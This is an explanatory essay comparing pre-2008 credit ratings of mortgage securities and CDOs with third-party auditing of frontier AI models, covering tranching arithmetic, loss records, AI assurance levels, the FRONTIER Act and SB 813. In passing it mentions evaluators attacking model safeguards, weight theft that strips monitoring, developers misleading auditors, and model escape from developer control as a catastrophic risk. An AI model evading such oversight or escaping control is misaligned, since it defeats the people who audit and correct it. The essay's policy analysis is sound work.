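# Credit Ratings of Mortgage Securities and the Certification of AI Systems: Where the Comparison Holds and Where It Fails

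## What is certified: a mortgage security and an AI model

Credit rating agencies are private companies that publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. The best known are Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Their top grade, AAA, means a very small chance of default or a very small expected loss. For most of their history they graded the bonds of individual borrowers. In the years before 2008 they also graded securities that banks had assembled from home loans and other debts, a business called structured finance. According to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), by mid-2007 the United States alone had 37,000 structured issues rated AAA. That year Moody's downgraded 14% of the claims it had initially rated AAA in one large class of these products, and by mid-2008 the market for new ones had almost closed.

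A credit rating is a form of certification, in which a third party publishes its judgment that a product meets a stated standard and others rely on that judgment without checking for themselves. Governments and AI companies are now setting up a similar system for AI models, with private auditors in the role of the rating agencies, and critics cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. A mortgage security and an AI model are very different things to certify, and how far the lessons of 2008 apply to AI depends on how each works.

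### Pooling and tranching

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays its holders out of the repayments on a pool of home loans. A bank gathers the loans and sells them to a separate legal entity, which keeps the risk off the bank's balance sheet. The entity then sells investors several claims on the repayments, called tranches, ranked by the order in which they absorb losses. This ranking allows some tranches to earn better ratings than the loans themselves would. If the claims were equal slices of the pool, each would be about as risky as the average loan in it.

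Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. The two bonds are pooled to back two claims, each promising $1. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if both bonds survive. The senior claim loses money only after the junior claim is worthless, so it fails only if both bonds default.

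How often that happens depends on how correlated the bonds' defaults are, which an investor can't learn by examining either bond alone. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim fails 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. An investor who would avoid either bond might happily buy that claim. If the bonds always default together, say because both borrowers work for the same factory, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, and the ranking has made it no safer than either bond.

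Default correlation is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how far defaults in a pool occur together. For two identical bonds the formula is short:

default correlation = (q − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that one given bond defaults and q is the chance that both do. The numerator is the excess of joint defaults over what independence would produce, and the denominator scales the result so that it reaches 1 when the bonds always default together. When p is 10%, the formula gives q = 1% + 9% × correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 gives the senior claim a 2.8% chance of default. The senior claim's grade depends on an estimate of that correlation.

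The same arithmetic shows that tranching moves risk from one claim to another without removing any. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, which happens 19% of the time if defaults are independent and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The two claims' chances of failing add up to 20% whatever the correlation, the same total as for the two plain bonds.

Larger pools move risk more efficiently. With a third bond and three claims, and still assuming that the bonds fail independently, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims that look safer than the underlying bonds.

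A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that draws on a pool of bonds or loans and comes in tranches in just this way. Before 2008 the pool often consisted of tranches of mortgage securities, so the process ran twice over the same home loans. The two-bond example extends to this case. Take the junior claim from one two-bond pool, with its 19% chance of default, and combine it with the junior claim from another. Issue a new junior and a new senior claim on the pair. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old junior claims do, and 19% of 19% is 3.6%. A claim built entirely out of leftovers now looks much safer than the original bonds, provided that defaults are independent across the two pools as well as within them. (If the pool consists of tranches of other CDOs, the trade calls the result a CDO-squared.)

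Coval and colleagues also simulated the construction at a more realistic size, with 40 pools of 100 bonds and numbers chosen to roughly resemble the market. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which would put its grade just below "investment grade", the upper part of the scale. A bond that defaulted still paid back half its value, and the default correlation was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the senior tranche lost money only after losses passed 12% of the pool. It qualified for AAA and accounted for 88% of the capital. The tranche that absorbed losses between 6% and 12% got BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The researchers then pooled the 40 BBB− tranches and divided that pool into tranches too. The middle and top tranches of this new pool both qualified for AAA. These grades don't depend on anyone cheating, and they are correct if the assumed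 numbers are correct.

### What a rating means

Depending on the agency and the kind of borrower, a rating expresses either the chance of default or the expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money that investors lose in a default. Fitch has used the history of corporate bonds to estimate default rates for its grades. Over ten years, 0.19% of AAA bonds default, compared with 0.89% of AA bonds, 7.26% of BBB− bonds and 10.18% of BB+ bonds, the first step below investment grade. If the 10% chance of default in the two-bond example covers ten years, the bonds would rate about BB+, and the senior claim would rate between AA and AA−, assuming the bonds default independently.

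The ten investment grades cover annual default rates from just 0.02% to 0.75%, so telling one grade from the next takes what Coval and colleagues call "a striking degree of precision". The agencies reply that their grades only rank securities from safer to less safe and do not forecast a default rate. That may be a fair account of what they promise, but Fitch used the default figures in its own model for rating CDOs, and so treated the grades as estimates of default rates there.

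Grading a tranche also differs from grading a company. An agency that rates one company's bond can ignore whether that company is likely to get into trouble at the same time as others, but the risk of a tranche depends mostly on how likely the underlying mortgages are to default together. The agencies had built their expertise on single companies, and they used the same letter grades for tranches.

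### What an AI auditor examines

For AI, the obvious thing to test is the model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators try to bring out its full ability. They might check whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through work on a dangerous pathogen. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time the evaluators use. If a model fails the test, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough.

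A model with dangerous abilities can still be acceptable to release if its safeguards hold up, so evaluators also attack them: the training that makes the model refuse certain requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. The safeguards depend on the company that runs them. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) can run the model without the filters or monitoring.

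In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such an audit as one in which a third party, with "deep, secure access to non-public information", rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. It would need access to the model's internals, the training process, the staff, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions.

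A frontier AI audit mostly examines a company. Brundage and colleagues favor this approach, arguing that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and management, and that a model can do harm even if it is used only inside the company. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and applies the result to the whole. Auditing a company in this way is more like the rating agencies' older work of judging individual companies than their grading of tranches. Several AI developers could still get into trouble at the same time.

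Audits differ in how much confidence they can support, and the same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to mark the difference:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor leans heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to get there soon.
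- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Neither level was technically or organizationally feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

In practice, an AI certificate today depends in good part on what the developer tells the auditor. If a developer misleads an AAL-1 auditor, the auditor may have no way to find out. Several of the paper's contributors work at organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and have a stake in a larger market for audits, but they make modest claims about what present audits can establish.

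### Law and practice in December 2026

Private AI auditing in the United States is currently based on a voluntary promise, a bill in Congress and a California law that doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

The promise dates from September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

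The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, 2026, each company is to have an outside auditor and an internal team "to monitor model safety", and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to the White House statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish anything, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has completed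 an assessment. It is also a little odd that the auditors are due a month before the companies' own internal standards.

Congress has a far more detailed scheme before it, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

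The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates compliance from adequacy. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had complied with its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body under federal license, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The two findings can differ because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

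To meet the bill's standard of adequacy, the developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only some kinds of incident qualify, including help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The IVO would report at least every six months. If it concluded between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplementary report.

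All this is still a proposal. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Mark (2026) wrote in a blog post, *No AI regulation until next year*, that on September 16 the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, declined to commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill and said the vote might not come until next year. On September 17, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

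California's measure is weaker, but it became law on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179, according to CalMatters' running record of the bill, *SB 813* (2026). Commentary from July 2026 that calls the bill a failure is out of date. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how auditors can apply for designation as IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the designation. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and the agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

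Revisions to SB 813 greatly weakened its certificate. Under the original draft, a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a complete defense in court. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit also changed. In an earlier version, it was to establish whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and the like. The agency must still consider whether a prospective IVO can assess a model's risks, but the enacted law defines the audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that compliance with state law requires.

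### A fixed pool and a changing model

A mortgage pool is largely fixed on the day the deal closes. Borrowers may stop paying and house prices may change, but the loans stay the same (though some CDO managers could trade part of their pools, within limits). Contracts specify what each borrower owes and which tranche bears which loss. The agency is therefore uncertain about what will happen to the borrowers, not about whether the security itself will change.

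An AI model and its uses can change after certification. The developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or change the software around it, and users find new uses for it. If the weights become public, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter the model, and no one can recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The FRONTIER Act also addresses such changes. Its term "substantial modification" covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, letting users fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model that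 poses an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would also cover any model made by modifying the original's weights.

The contrast has a limit, because a particular set of weights is a file that an auditor can keep and test again years later, which nobody can do with a mortgage pool. But the system people use changes, and a certificate for last year's version may have little to do with the current one.

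Defaults can show that a credit rating was wrong. A tranche's contract states how many dollars it owes and when, so it is clear whether the tranche has paid. One default proves little about a grade, but anyone can count defaults across thousands of securities. If 5% of AA bonds defaulted within ten years, compared with Fitch's figure of 0.89%, the grade would have been wrong by a measurable amount.

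"Adequately safe" has no such unit. The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act would have an IVO weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small probability of mass death, but the bill provides no scale for comparing them. An organization that wants a license would propose its own benchmarks and metrics, subject to federal approval and minimum requirements. Applicants under SB 813 will do much the same. Two competent IVOs could both follow the rules and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Observing the model in use wouldn't quickly show which was right, because a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

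Given differences this large, surface similarities between rating agencies and AI auditors prove very little. Both are private, both judge products that outsiders can't easily inspect, and both may take their fees from the companies they judge, but the same is true of many financial auditors and product testing laboratories. Anyone arguing from 2008 has to identify the mechanism that made the ratings fail and show that it is also at work in AI. In the two-bond example, the senior claim is far riskier than its grade if the bonds default together and the agency assumed that they wouldn't. That is a warning for AI auditors only if their verdicts depend on a similar assumption, for instance that a model's several safeguards will not all fail at once.

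## How wrong the mortgage ratings were, and when it showed

Most of the AAA-rated securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) did not collapse, contrary to the usual account of 2008. That account is much more accurate for the collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that banks built from mortgage securities. Explaining why the ratings failed requires knowing which ones did.

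### Losses on mortgage securities

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, assembled payment records, mainly from Bloomberg, for 143,232 mortgage securities from 8,615 deals between 1987 and 2013. They left out securities with a government-backed guarantee because investors had never expected to lose much on them. They measured losses through the end of 2013 on securities issued up to 2008.

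On average, the AAA securities lost about 2.3% (2.2% in the detailed tables) of their principal, the sum investors originally lent. Those backed by subprime loans lost 0.42%, and those backed by prime loans, which went to borrowers with good credit, lost 1.3%. Losses were highest, at 6.5%, for those backed by Alt-A loans, a category between prime and subprime that often lacked full paperwork.

Losses on AAA securities varied greatly by year of issue. Those issued before 2003 lost almost nothing, those from 2003 to 2005 lost 0.3%, and those from 2006 to 2008 lost nearly 5%. Even in those last years, subprime AAA securities lost less than 0.7%, while Alt-A AAA securities lost 9.5%.

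These losses are small compared with the popular story, but large for securities rated AAA. According to Moody's published table of expected losses, AAA securities should lose 0.0055% of their principal on average over ten years, AA securities no more than 0.22%, and BBB− securities 3.35%. AAA mortgage securities therefore lost about 400 times as much as expected for their grade, and the subprime ones about 76 times as much. Ospina and Uhlig describe the AAA record as "ok" compared with the conventional narrative, but add that it was anything but ok for securities with that grade.

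Bad luck only partly excuses the agencies. An expected loss is an average over many possible futures, and these securities went through only one, a very bad one. But suppose AAA mortgage securities lose 2.2% in a decade with a housing crash and nothing in any other decade. Their expected loss is then 0.0055% only if a crash comes in one decade out of 400, or about once in 4,000 years, yet the Great Depression had ended less than 70 years before.

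The grades below AAA failed outright. AA securities lost 33% of their principal, A securities 39% and BBB securities 47%. For securities issued from 2006 to 2008, the figures were roughly 56%, 71% and 71%. But these lower grades made up less than 14% of the market by value, so the loss across all grades was only about 6%. About 65% of securities lost less than 5%, and nearly 20% lost more than 95%. One would expect this split from thin tranches, because a small rise in the pool's losses can take a tranche from no loss to a total loss.

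Ospina and Uhlig also checked whether the grades at least ranked the securities correctly. The ranking was wrong if any loss counts, since 28% of AAA securities had some loss, compared with 16% of AA securities. But the AAA losses were usually small. When the researchers counted only losses above 10% and used what was known about each pool at the time, 3% of AAA securities looked riskier than the average AA one. They conclude that the agencies got the rankings about right. These results count more against a grade that expresses the chance of default than against one that expresses expected loss. The researchers also think the agencies lowered their standards during the boom, because later securities did worse even after adjusting for house prices.

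### Losses on CDOs

None of these figures covers CDOs, which Ospina and Uhlig deliberately left out. In *Collateral Damage* (2012), Cordell, Huang and Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia identified 727 publicly traded CDOs of structured securities from 1999 to 2007, with a total value of $641 billion. They estimated that investors would never get back $420 billion of that, or 65%.

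The estimate depends little on forecasting, because 71% of the write-downs had already happened by March 2011. For the rest, the researchers valued more than 23,000 securities still in the pools and ran the proceeds through each CDO's payment rules. The working paper *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* cites five other studies, from 2009 to 2019, that also documented extremely poor performance.

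Side by side, the two records show how differently the same letters performed:

| Grade at issue | Mortgage securities: principal lost by end of 2013, from Ospina and Uhlig | CDOs: average write-down, from Cordell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2.2% | 55% (senior AAA), 80% (junior AAA) |
| AA | 33% | more than 90% |
| A | 39% | more than 90% |
| BBB | 47% | more than 90% |

More than half of the junior AAA tranches lost everything. With a 55% loss in the crash calculation above, the senior CDO tranches deserved their AAA ratings only if such a crash happens about once every 100,000 years.

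The $420 billion lost on CDOs of mortgage securities is more than the $314 billion that Ospina and Uhlig counted on the mortgage securities themselves, mainly because CDOs could lose money on bonds they didn't own. The two totals also come from different dates and methods. About $201 billion of the CDOs' holdings were credit default swaps, contracts in which one side pays the other if a particular bond fails, and any number of CDOs could bet on the same bond. Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 subprime bonds with a BBB grade and found them in CDOs 36,901 times, which turned $64 billion of bonds into $140 billion of CDO holdings. When one CDO held a tranche of another, the same loss counted in both. The two totals should not be added together, because CDOs pass on losses from the mortgage securities. Part of the $420 billion was also a gain for whoever had taken the other side of the swaps.

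### Certificates built on other certificates

The CDOs did so badly because they bought lower-rated subprime bonds. By value, only about 1% of AAA subprime bonds went into CDOs. From 2002 until the subprime market shut down in late 2006, around 90% of the BBB bonds did.

In an average subprime deal, the AAA tranche lost money only after losses in the loan pool passed 23%, while the BBB tranches were wiped out by the time losses reached 8%. In early 2007, forecasters expected subprime pools to lose between 3% and 5%. Losses roughly twice that high would wipe out the BBB tranches without causing any loss to the AAA tranche in the same deal.

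A CDO made of BBB tranches had a cushion of its own, which averaged 25% for its junior AAA tranche. On paper it was better protected than the AAA tranche of a subprime deal. But the cushion helps only if some of the BBB tranches in the pool survive while others fail. If losses reach 8% in all the subprime deals at once, every bond in the CDO is worthless, and so is every tranche of the CDO, including the AAA ones. (For prime and Alt-A deals, the AAA cushion averaged only 6%. That probably explains why subprime loans, which the agencies trusted least, ended up behind the safest AAA securities.)

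The agencies made one error when they graded the mortgage securities and another when they graded the CDOs, and they used the first grades to produce the second. According to Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, an agency that had already rated an asset in the pool used that grade at face value, and if a rival had rated the asset, the agency usually lowered the grade a little. An analyst grading a CDO in 2006 would thus have started from BBB grades on tranches that were going to lose around 70% of their principal, then assumed that the tranches were unlikely to fail together.

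Others in the chain also relied on the ratings. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report (2011), draws on an interview with Wing Chau, whose two firms selected the assets for many CDOs. Chau said he relied on the rating agencies and that the stability of the ratings had lulled him. Michael Lamont, a former co-head of CDOs at Deutsche Bank, told the commission that it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models made the right assumptions. Yet almost every security in the chain could be traced back to the original mortgages, as Cordell and colleagues point out, and they did their own count that way.

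Their statistical analysis also allows a rough test of whether extra layers increased losses. They compared the 727 CDOs by what each held, adjusting for size, year of issue and other features. Each extra dollar of subprime bonds in the pool was associated with about 16 cents more in write-downs. Each extra dollar of tranches from other CDOs, which had been through the process at least twice, was associated with 32 cents more. This result is consistent with the table, but the comparison can't separate the effect of layering from that of poor bonds, because the CDO tranches that ended up in other CDOs were mostly the low-graded ones that dealers couldn't sell elsewhere.

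AAA tranches rated by all three agencies performed no better than those rated only by Moody's and S&P. The researchers take this as a sign that the agencies' models were very similar.

So the worst failure came where a certifier treated an existing certificate as a fact about the product. An AI certifier would do the same if it approved a medical chatbot because someone else had certified the underlying model.

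### From the first warnings to the losses

The other half of the comparison concerns timing. The record is a bit more complicated than the usual view that a mortgage rating is tested once, years later, when the losses arrive.

S&P was warning about mortgage securities long before it downgraded many of them. Vickie Tillman, the head of S&P's ratings business, gave the Senate banking committee a dated list of these warnings (*Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman*, 2007). It begins with a January 19, 2006 article about "increasing risks" to credit quality. In June 2006 S&P raised the cushion it required for new subprime deals. Its subprime downgrades rose from 34 in the first quarter of that year to 46 in the second and 87 in the third, still a tiny share of the thousands of securities it had rated. *Ratings under fire* (Alexander and Ahmad, autumn 2007) reports that by late 2006 all three agencies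 had warned of a significant deterioration in the subprime loans of 2005 and 2006.

In February 2007 S&P warned that it might downgrade deals that were less than a year or so old, something it had never done before. The large downgrades began in July, when Moody's and S&P lowered hundreds of subprime ratings within a few days. Moody's began downgrading CDOs in October. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. These later dates and figures come from the Senate investigations subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

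One reason for the delay is that new loans take time to go bad. Only in July 2007 did S&P say that loans made in late 2005 and much of 2006 had "sufficient seasoning" to reveal a trend, in an announcement quoted in CalculatedRisk's *S&P Changes Subprime Ratings Methodology* (2007). The agencies also did not always use the information they had. Griffin and Tang found that the staff who monitored existing CDO ratings at one agency made more accurate assumptions than the staff who had issued them, but that the agency apparently ignored the monitoring staff's signals to downgrade.

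The warnings came first, then the downgrades, then the actual losses on the mortgage securities. In Ospina and Uhlig's data, the losses start only after the end of 2007. The first substantial losses came roughly two years after S&P's first warning.

Because of this order, S&P's record still looked excellent by the most natural measure, the default rate, when Tillman testified on September 26, 2007. Of the US mortgage securities S&P had graded AAA since the late 1970s, 0.04% had defaulted, compared with 1.09% of those graded BBB. Tillman pointed out that these rates were lower than those for corporate bonds with the same grades, and that upgrades had outnumbered downgrades by about seven to one between 1994 and 2006. She argued that if S&P had inflated its grades to please the banks that paid for them, the defaults and downgrades would show it.

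There is no reason to doubt her figures, but they were almost no evidence about the ratings that mattered, those on securities from 2006 and 2007. Most of the record came from older securities, whose borrowers had enjoyed years of rising house prices. The 2006 and 2007 securities were also in the total, and they counted as successes because they had not had time to fail. Their ground truth, meaning the later facts that show whether a certificate was right or wrong, did not exist yet, so an overseer who judged the agencies purely by results in September 2007 would have passed them.

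Fitch had a better argument for waiting. Its chief credit officer for Europe, Richard Hunter, told Alexander and Ahmad that the agency had started the year by looking at $173 billion of subprime securities from 2006 and had downgraded only $18 billion. He said it would have been more disruptive to put the whole amount on notice and then confirm the other $155 billion. That disruption is a real drawback, and a certifier that issues a warning after every bad month will soon be ignored. But $18 billion was only about a tenth of the total. In Ospina and Uhlig's data, 18% of subprime principal was rated below AAA, and even the AA subprime securities of 2006 to 2008 went on to lose about 63%. If Fitch's $173 billion had a similar mix, the agency still had many more downgrades to make.

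The downgrades themselves also did harm. Insurance Journal (2011) quoted the Senate subcommittee's view that the "sudden mass downgrades", perhaps more than any other single event, were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". Some regulated investors may buy only investment-grade securities, so downgrades below that grade led to forced sales. On Moody's table, an expected loss of more than 3.35% over ten years is enough to put a security below investment grade.

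Ospina and Uhlig doubt that bad mortgage ratings can explain the crisis. They calculate that total losses on the securities they studied were under $350 billion, less than 2.5% of US GDP, and challenge theorists to explain how losses of that size could bring on a world recession. Their result can be reconciled with the subcommittee's, because they counted what borrowers eventually failed to repay, while the subcommittee described what happened when investors suddenly lost faith in thousands of ratings, including CDO ratings. That loss of faith came before the repayment losses and didn't have to be proportionate to them.

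### Many loans, few observations

Even when the losses arrived, an agency could learn less from them than the number of loans suggests. A mortgage pool may contain 5,000 loans, which would give a very precise estimate of the default rate if their defaults were independent. But the borrowers all live through the same economy. Ospina and Uhlig estimate that each additional 1% fall in local house prices between 2006 and 2009 went with a further loss of about 0.5% of a security's principal, so loans in the same region, and to some extent across the country, did well or badly together.

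A standard piece of statistics shows how much information this destroys. Let p be each loan's chance of default, N the number of loans and ρ the default correlation between any two of them. With independent loans, the variance of the share that defaults is p × (1 − p) / N. Correlation adds a term for every pair of loans, and the variance becomes:

variance = [p × (1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

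The number of independent loans that would give the same variance is therefore:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 5,000 loans and a correlation of 0.05, which is not especially high, the denominator is about 251 and the effective number of loans is about 20. Suppose 10% of the loans default. If the loans were independent, the standard error of that figure, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true long-run rate, would be 0.4 percentage points. With an effective number of 20, it is 6.7 points, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 15%.

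Adding more loans does little to help, because the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ as N grows. That limit is 20 here, and the first hundred loans already bring the effective number to 17. Data from a different downturn, or at least from a stretch of years with a different economy, would help, but getting it means waiting for those conditions to occur. The formula is a simplification, since it gives every pair of loans the same correlation. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the effective number to about 98, while 0.20, the figure that Coval and colleagues used within their simulated pools, would cut it to 5.

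The agencies were familiar with this arithmetic. Griffin and Tang describe a "correlation measure" that one of them published for its CDOs: the standard deviation of the pool's defaults divided by what it would be if the assets were uncorrelated. For assets of equal size and risk, this is the square root of the second bracket in the variance formula. It averaged 1.78. The average CDO that Cordell and colleagues studied had 137 assets. A measure of 1.78 for a pool of that size means that the agency treated it as equivalent to about 43 independent assets, which implies a default correlation of about 0.016. At a correlation of 0.20, the same pool would have been equivalent to about 5. (The two samples don't match exactly, so this is only a rough guide.)

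The same problem affects any track record from a single period. Tillman's seven upgrades for every downgrade came from thousands of securities, but nearly all of them had benefited from the same housing boom. The problem also limits what anyone can conclude from the crash. Ospina and Uhlig say that everything they infer is conditional on the 2008 crisis, because "this is the only set of observations we got". They can measure the securities' losses in that crisis but can't say how large the losses would have been in an ordinary recession.

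### Did delinquencies and prices show it earlier?

Some signs of trouble were visible before the losses. Investors received a monthly report on each deal, and borrowers usually miss several payments before a lender takes the house. By September 2007, S&P had noticed several patterns in such data that its models had not predicted. Borrowers with high credit scores were behaving as people with much lower scores used to. People were falling behind on their mortgages while still paying their credit cards, whereas in the past they had generally done the opposite. An unprecedented number had stopped paying very soon after taking out the loan. Loans from 2004 and most of 2005 had not shown these patterns, even though they shared many of the same features.

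That was evidence about the ratings themselves. S&P's model estimated a borrower's chance of default from credit scores and other facts about the borrower. If a score of 700 no longer indicated the same risk as before, the model's output was wrong whatever happened to house prices. An agency could learn this within months, without waiting for a security to lose money. Monthly reports are still correlated, however, because twelve reports on the same 5,000 loans mostly reflect the same economy. They can allow an earlier verdict without making it much more precise.

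Market prices seemed to offer an even faster signal. From January 2006 traders could use the ABX, a set of indexes that each tracked the prices of 20 recent subprime securities. An index should fall as soon as traders expect more defaults. Prices did move before ratings. Several large hedge funds with subprime holdings had collapsed before the big downgrades began. Donald van Deventer, who ran a firm that competed with the rating agencies, told Alexander and Ahmad that some CDOs had lost half their value without a similarly severe rating change.

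But a price also reflects fear, forced selling and the difficulty of finding a buyer. Ospina and Uhlig cite a 2011 study by Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, who found that prices of the AAA index during the crisis did not fit any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults, and that changes in those prices were only weakly related to how the underlying loans were doing. The eventual losses support this finding, since the AAA subprime securities of 2006 to 2008 had lost less than 0.7% by the end of 2013. Someone who read the index as a forecast of defaults would have wrongly rejected the AAA ratings, which were the most accurate of the grades.

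The finding is about AAA securities during a panic, and it doesn't show that prices were useless as a warning. BBB securities from the same years lost around 70%, so a collapse in their price would have been a sound forecast. An agency could reasonably have treated a sharp fall in prices as a reason to review its ratings, but it could not have determined the correct rating from the price.

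## Testing a released AI model again

In 2006 a rating agency could rerun its calculations with more pessimistic assumptions, but it couldn't observe how the borrowers in a mortgage pool would behave in a housing crash until one happened. An AI auditor who thinks of a better test can run it right away, even on a model released the year before.

Re-probing means testing an AI model again after its certification or release, often with better methods. It is the strongest reason to expect AI certificates to do better than mortgage ratings did, and it depends on four premises:

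- The model persists after release, so a later test examines the same thing as the earlier one.
- People other than the developer can test it.
- New tests add information.
- Someone can correct the certificate, and act on the correction, before the harm occurs.

### Whether the model persists

Testers need a copy of a model's weights to repeat a test exactly, but outside testers rarely have the weights of the leading commercial models. They instead send requests to the developer's servers, as customers do, and the developer decides how long a model stays available.

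The evaluator METR ran into this problem when it revised its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) published new horizons based on a larger set of tasks, but for only 14 of the 33 models it had originally measured. Some of the others were no longer public, some would have needed large changes to METR's software, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR managed to run the new tasks on o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 before they became unavailable.

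A model can also change while keeping its name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two saved versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI's staff knew which version they were testing, but a tester who uses the public service may not, and could attribute a gain to a better test when it came from different weights.

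Rerunning the old test alongside the new one is a partial safeguard, since a changed score on the old test suggests that the model has changed. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated checks for such changes, and deeper reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

Models with public weights largely escape the problem. Anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can neither retire it nor alter it.

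### Who can test it

Anyone with an account can test a public model, and some evaluators publish enough data for others to check their conclusions without running new tests. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging their successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts as well raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the pace of improvement from model to model by less than 10%. Outsiders could also reanalyze data on mortgage securities, as Cordell and colleagues did when they traced subprime bonds through hundreds of CDOs, but they could never run a new experiment on the mortgages.

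Outside assessors have much less access to anything the public can't use. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Developers who grant more access usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

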